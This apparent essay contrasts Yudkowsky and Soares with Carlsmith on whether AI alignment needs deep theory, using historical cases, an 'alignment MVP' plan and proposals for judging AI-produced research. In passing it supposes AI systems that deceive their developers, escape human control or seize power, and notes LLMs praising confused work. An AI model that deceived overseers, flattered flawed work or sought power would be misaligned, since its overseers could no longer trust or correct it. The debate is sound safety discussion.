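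Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people will know what to do with such warnings. The page *Won’t there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* on their website compares AI companies to OceanGate, which took paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic in a carbon-fibre submersible. Its director of marine operations warned in January 2018 that repeated dives could damage the hull and that a hull can fail within milliseconds, too fast for monitoring to help. OceanGate fired him. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. The company then made several more deep dives without trouble. In June 2023 the hull imploded, killing everyone aboard.

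OceanGate had measurements but no theory of which ones were dangerous. It could have made up for this without a deep theory by building several hulls and putting each through repeated pressure cycles, with nobody inside, until it failed. That would have given it a shallow rule, such as "never use a hull for more than so many dives", which would have been enough for hulls of that design. The example supports Yudkowsky and Soares only if AI developers can't safely test an AI until it fails, and they may not be able to if the AI could take over the world.

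### Aligning only the next generation

Another way to shorten the distance is to align only the next generation of AI and have it help with the one after. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith calls the system needed for this an *alignment MVP*, meaning an AI that safely does every kind of thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. The idea comes from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. MVP stands for "minimum viable product", a business term for the simplest version of a product that works.

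Carlsmith argues that an alignment MVP is a better target than an aligned superintelligence. It can't be harder to build, since an aligned superintelligence could do the same research. Anyone able to build the superintelligence could therefore build the MVP first and have fast, plentiful help. People might also be able to build only the MVP on their own, and then build an aligned superintelligence with its help. Companies already expect to increase capability this way, with AIs gradually taking over research from humans.

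He allows for a partial handover, in which people let automated research proceed and step in only when they find a problem. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, he writes that controlling AI systems' motivations will take significant scientific progress, which he hopes AI labour will speed up.

Whether such a chain is safe depends on how the risk changes from one generation to the next. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the first generation is misaligned and nobody notices. This figure and the others here are invented.

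| Risk in each later generation | Chance of at least one unnoticed failure |
|---|---|
| Stays at 2% | 33% after 20 generations |
| Halves each time, because better AI does better alignment research | Under 4%, however many generations follow |
| Doubles each time, because stronger AI is harder to check | 82% after six generations |

Carlsmith hopes for something like the middle row, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect something worse than the last row. They argue in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, on their website, that a real solution would require a much better understanding of intelligence, on which scientists have made little progress in seventy years. In their view, an AI that could supply that understanding would already be clever enough to deceive its developers. Soares also expects AI to help with capabilities long before it helps with alignment.

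Carlsmith's partial answer is that any AI that could escape human control should also be capable of expert alignment research, so there should be a period when somebody has a useful assistant. A reader objected that a million fast-thinking systems with Stalin's abilities might be better at seizing power than at alignment research. Carlsmith accepted that this may be true for some range of abilities but doesn't regard it as the main case. He also worries about more ordinary failures, such as developers giving an aligned assistant too little time or computing power.

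### When engineering came before theory

People have often made things work before they could explain them. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712. James Watt greatly improved the engine in the 1760s. He knew Joseph Black, the discoverer of latent heat, but later wrote that his improvements had not come from Black's theory, although Black's way of reasoning and experimenting had helped him. Sadi Carnot published a general theory of heat engines only in 1824, and the laws of thermodynamics followed around 1850.

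The industry also survived the boiler accidents that came with higher pressures. An explosion on the steamboat *Sultana* in 1865 killed more than 1,100 people, but engineers elsewhere could study it and build safer boilers.

People draw opposite lessons from the Wright brothers. In one version, their rivals fitted engines to aircraft they couldn't steer and crashed, while the Wrights solved steering first, and AI developers should do the same. A commenter on Soares's post objects that the Wrights mainly worked on making gliders fly better, and cites an aviation expert who says they quickly solved control once their glider was good enough.

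Both versions leave something out. The Wrights tested their steering method on a kite in 1899, before they had a glider that could carry anyone, so they did take control seriously from the start. But they also had to discover that the accepted figures for lift were wrong. Engineers calculated lift in pounds as

lift = *k* × area × speed² × *C*

with the wing's area in square feet and the speed in miles per hour. *C* depends on the wing's shape and angle. The usual value for *k* was 0.005, but the true value is about 0.0033. For a wing of 290 square feet at 20 miles an hour, with a *C* of 0.5, the old value gives 290 pounds of lift and the true one gives 191. A glider that weighed 240 pounds with its pilot would have flown on paper and stayed on the ground. The Wrights found such errors by flying gliders and then testing some 200 small wings in a wind tunnel. They learned about lift and control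 together, with machines that flew low and slowly enough to crash without killing them.

Medicine offers a third case, which Yudkowsky and Soares raise themselves. They say doctors who believed in the four humours could have proposed many cures for rabies and none would have worked. That is true, but Louis Pasteur first gave a person a rabies vaccine in 1885, before anybody knew that viruses existed. He had the right general idea that microbes cause disease, and he had tested the vaccine on dogs.

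| Case | First success | Theory that explained it | Who suffered the early failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | 1712 | Thermodynamics, about 1850 | Crews, passengers and bystanders |
| Powered flight | 1903 | Theory of wings, about 1918 | Pilots and their passengers |
| Rabies vaccine | 1885 | Discovery of viruses, 1890s | Mainly laboratory animals |

These cases show that people can sometimes build something safely without a deep theory of it, but they don't refute Soares, whose argument also relies on the claim that people may not survive the first serious failure. In each case, engineers had many attempts, and each failure harmed only a small part of the world.

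Nuclear physicists once faced a possible failure that nobody could have corrected. Before the first atomic test in 1945, they asked whether the explosion might start a fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air and burn the whole atmosphere. They calculated that the hot gas would lose energy faster than the reaction could replace it, and they were right. But in 1954 American designers expected a hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons, and it yielded 15, because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. A deep theory can get people through a test they can't repeat, but the people using it can still leave something important out of the calculation.

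### Whether there is a theory to find

Even if alignment needs a deep theory of agents, there may not be one. Researchers in agent foundations often say that "we are confused about agency" and that people should delay advanced AI until mathematicians have done more work. The forum post *"We are confused about agency"* argues against this slogan, although its writer works in the field and thinks nobody is ready to build superintelligence safely.

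The word "confused" suggests that people lack even the right concepts. The writer is about 65% confident that they don't. Statistics, economics, game theory and computer science have all studied agents, and they share powerful ideas such as probability. Few people have learned enough of these fields to see how they fit together, so agency may look more mysterious than it is.

The writer compares agency to biological life. All living things are subject to evolution and thermodynamics, and nearly all carry genetic information in DNA, but their mechanisms vary widely and nobody expects one short theory to cover them. The writer recommends working on narrower puzzles, such as what it would mean for a powerful learning system to store its knowledge in a form people can read, or how one system could reliably let another correct it.

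One reader replied that the slogan instead means that the limitations of expected utility theory may be clues to a better theory, as physicists' difficulties with space and time were before Einstein. The writer answered that expected utility theory works well for ideal agents, but saw no particular reason to expect an elegant theory of *bounded* agents, which have limited time and memory.

Chess illustrates why. The theory of perfect play fits in a sentence: choose the move with the best result if both sides play perfectly from then on. Nobody can follow it, because there are more than 10⁴⁰ possible positions. Programs that play well use large networks or long lists of rules of thumb, and no short theory explains all their moves. Some simple regularities still hold, such as that more thinking time generally makes a program stronger, with diminishing gains. A theory of bounded agents might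 similarly contain many partial laws without a single principle behind them.

Another participant argued that a theory of bounded agents should turn into the theory of ideal agents as the bounds loosen, just as relativity gives Newton's results at low speeds. The writer pointed out that this is a requirement for any such theory, not evidence that one exists.

The writer also doubts that there is a clean general answer to what determines a mind's effects on the world, and compares this to asking what determines how an embryo or an ecosystem develops. A critic called these poor comparisons because an embryo goes through a set of narrow adaptations and can't return to its path after a disturbance, while a mind can aim itself at a result. The contrast between an embryo and a mind is less sharp than that, because some embryos can recover from a disturbance. In the 1890s the biologist Hans Driesch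 separated the first two cells of a sea urchin embryo, and each grew into a complete, smaller larva. Biologists can learn a great deal about how such repair works without a single equation for development. The critic's point is stronger for ecosystems, which have no particular end state to return to.

The critic also warned that people can't easily see which concepts they lack. Biologists in 1900 knew about evolution but not about the networks of genes that switch each other on and off, and they could not have named this gap. A system can also follow clear principles even if its details are complicated. A laptop's operating system has to handle the keyboard, the screen and many other devices, but programmers organised it in layers that people can understand.

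If there is no general theory, a theory of one kind of agent might still be enough. Programmers can't check every possible program, but they can write a program so that they can prove what it does. The post's writer similarly thinks alignment requires clarity about a specific agent, not about all agents. Developers would then have to choose a design because they understand it, and LLM developers don't do this.

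### Three ways to judge research

Whatever kind of theory alignment needs, somebody has to recognise it. Carlsmith divides research into three kinds according to how people judge it.

- *Number-go-up* research has a clear measure, and people ask whether the measure improved. Much research on AI capabilities is like this.
- *Normal science* produces experiments, hypotheses and predictions that other researchers can test. Carlsmith includes mathematics because people have strong methods for checking proofs.
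- In *conceptual research*, neither experiments nor proofs help much, and people have to judge the work by thinking about it. Examples include philosophy and forecasts of the distant future.

Carlsmith's categories depend on whether an idea can be tested, not on how clever it is. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but he wouldn't count it as conceptual research because scientists could test it. He is fairly optimistic about the large part of alignment research that resembles normal science, because people have a good record of judging such work, much better than their record in philosophy.

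A commenter argued that normal science relies on conceptual work more than this suggests. He had wanted to know how quickly nerve cells reabsorb the chemicals they release to signal to each other, and found two figures, about 1 millisecond and about 10. A researcher who trusted only experiments could repeat both measurements, get the same results and conclude that biology is complicated. The commenter thought one experiment had measured something else. The chemical may leave the gap between two cells well before a cell reabsorbs it, so measuring how quickly the gap clears doesn't show how long reabsorption takes. He expects that some alignment experiments also don't measure what their authors think they do.

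Carlsmith agreed that scientists need such insights, but said that once somebody proposes this one, others can test it. The commenter replied that nobody can easily check whether an insight is missing. A person can examine a supposed gap that an AI identifies in a paper, but learns much less from an AI's verdict that the paper is fine. LLMs already praise work that contains serious confusions.

Carlsmith answered that the same problem occurs when an AI proposes improvements to AI systems, so companies have a strong financial reason to solve it. That is somewhat reassuring, but a company that misses a better design only loses money and can try again. Another reader pointed out that companies can ultimately measure capabilities by revenue, but have only fallible human judgement to assess alignment.

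### Work that looks right and fails later

The dispute matters most when AI systems do the research. An AI could produce a theory that convinces experts and explains every current model but fails on the first superintelligence. The automated researchers that did so well with weak supervisors are a mild example. One of their best methods made the student worse at programming, which researchers discovered because they could check programs.

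In another online discussion, one participant argued that AI design will change fundamentally at least once before superintelligence, so most progress on today's methods won't carry over. To recognise research that will still apply after the change, people would need to understand a good deal about generalisation themselves. Otherwise they would accept whatever looks good.

A second participant questioned whether fields depend so much on single breakthroughs. Many advance through small, independent improvements, and AI has improved through better data, network designs and training algorithms, which developers can mostly combine. This participant also thought people could hand the work to an AI without judging each result, if other evidence showed that the AI had good judgement. With careful use of current methods, the risk of handing over to a superintelligence might fall to perhaps 25%.

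The first participant replied that a safe handover already requires people to solve the central problems of alignment, which are detecting plausible but wrong work and ensuring that an AI's successors stay aligned. People trust doctors whose reasoning they can't follow, but only because earlier patients recovered. An AI might earn trust in the same way in fields where people can check its work, but its judgement could still be worse in fields where they can't.

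### Proposals for judging conceptual work

Carlsmith wants to combine two ways of evaluating research produced by AI. The first is to examine the research itself, using other AI systems to point out flaws. He doubts that this can always work, because it seems hard to help untrained online workers judge new research in string theory. The second is to examine the AI that produced the research by studying how it behaves on questions with known answers, inspecting its internals, and checking that it isn't deliberately misleading people. He hopes automated researchers will first do a huge amount of testable work to improve these methods, and that people can then use them on conceptual questions.

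One could add a method for estimating how much reviewers have missed, which biologists use to count animals and software engineers have used to count bugs. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 flaws in a theory, another finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. If they worked independently, the estimated total is

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

They have found 25 different flaws, so about five remain. But if both reviewers are copies of the same LLM, they will tend to find the same flaws and miss the same ones. If they had 14 flaws in common, the estimated total would drop to about 21. They would also have found 21 different flaws, so the theory would seem to have none left. The method therefore needs reviewers that think differently, and it can't reveal a flaw that none of them can see.

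Soares asks theorists to demonstrate their understanding, for example by writing a small program by hand that does something previously possible only by training a network, or by predicting a network's strange errors before anyone has observed them. He imagines several teams with such achievements and competing theories of how AI will change as it grows. Officials could then follow the scientists' consensus and license each increase in capability to test a particular theory. He thinks a civilisation could perhaps survive this arrangement. It would turn much of the conceptual work into normal science, which Carlsmith also wants. Soares would require that change before capability increases, while Carlsmith expects more capable AI to help achieve it.

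Neither proposal guarantees that institutions will listen. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of passwords. At 1,000 guesses a second, it would take over 550 years to try every password made of four common words drawn at random from a list of 2,048. A typical short password with symbols substituted for some letters would take about three days and is harder to remember. The man who wrote the American guidelines recommending such passwords apologised in 2017, but many banks still required them in 2025. The mathematics is simple and the experts had agreed, but a bank's chief executive may not know which expert to believe.

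Soares expects officials to find it especially hard to keep refusing permission when they can't say what is missing. One reader disagreed, because American ethics boards already refuse medical experiments in this way. If developers have to prove that a system is safe, officials only need to notice when a developer's theory has not predicted anything that rival theories got wrong, rather than identify the correct theory.
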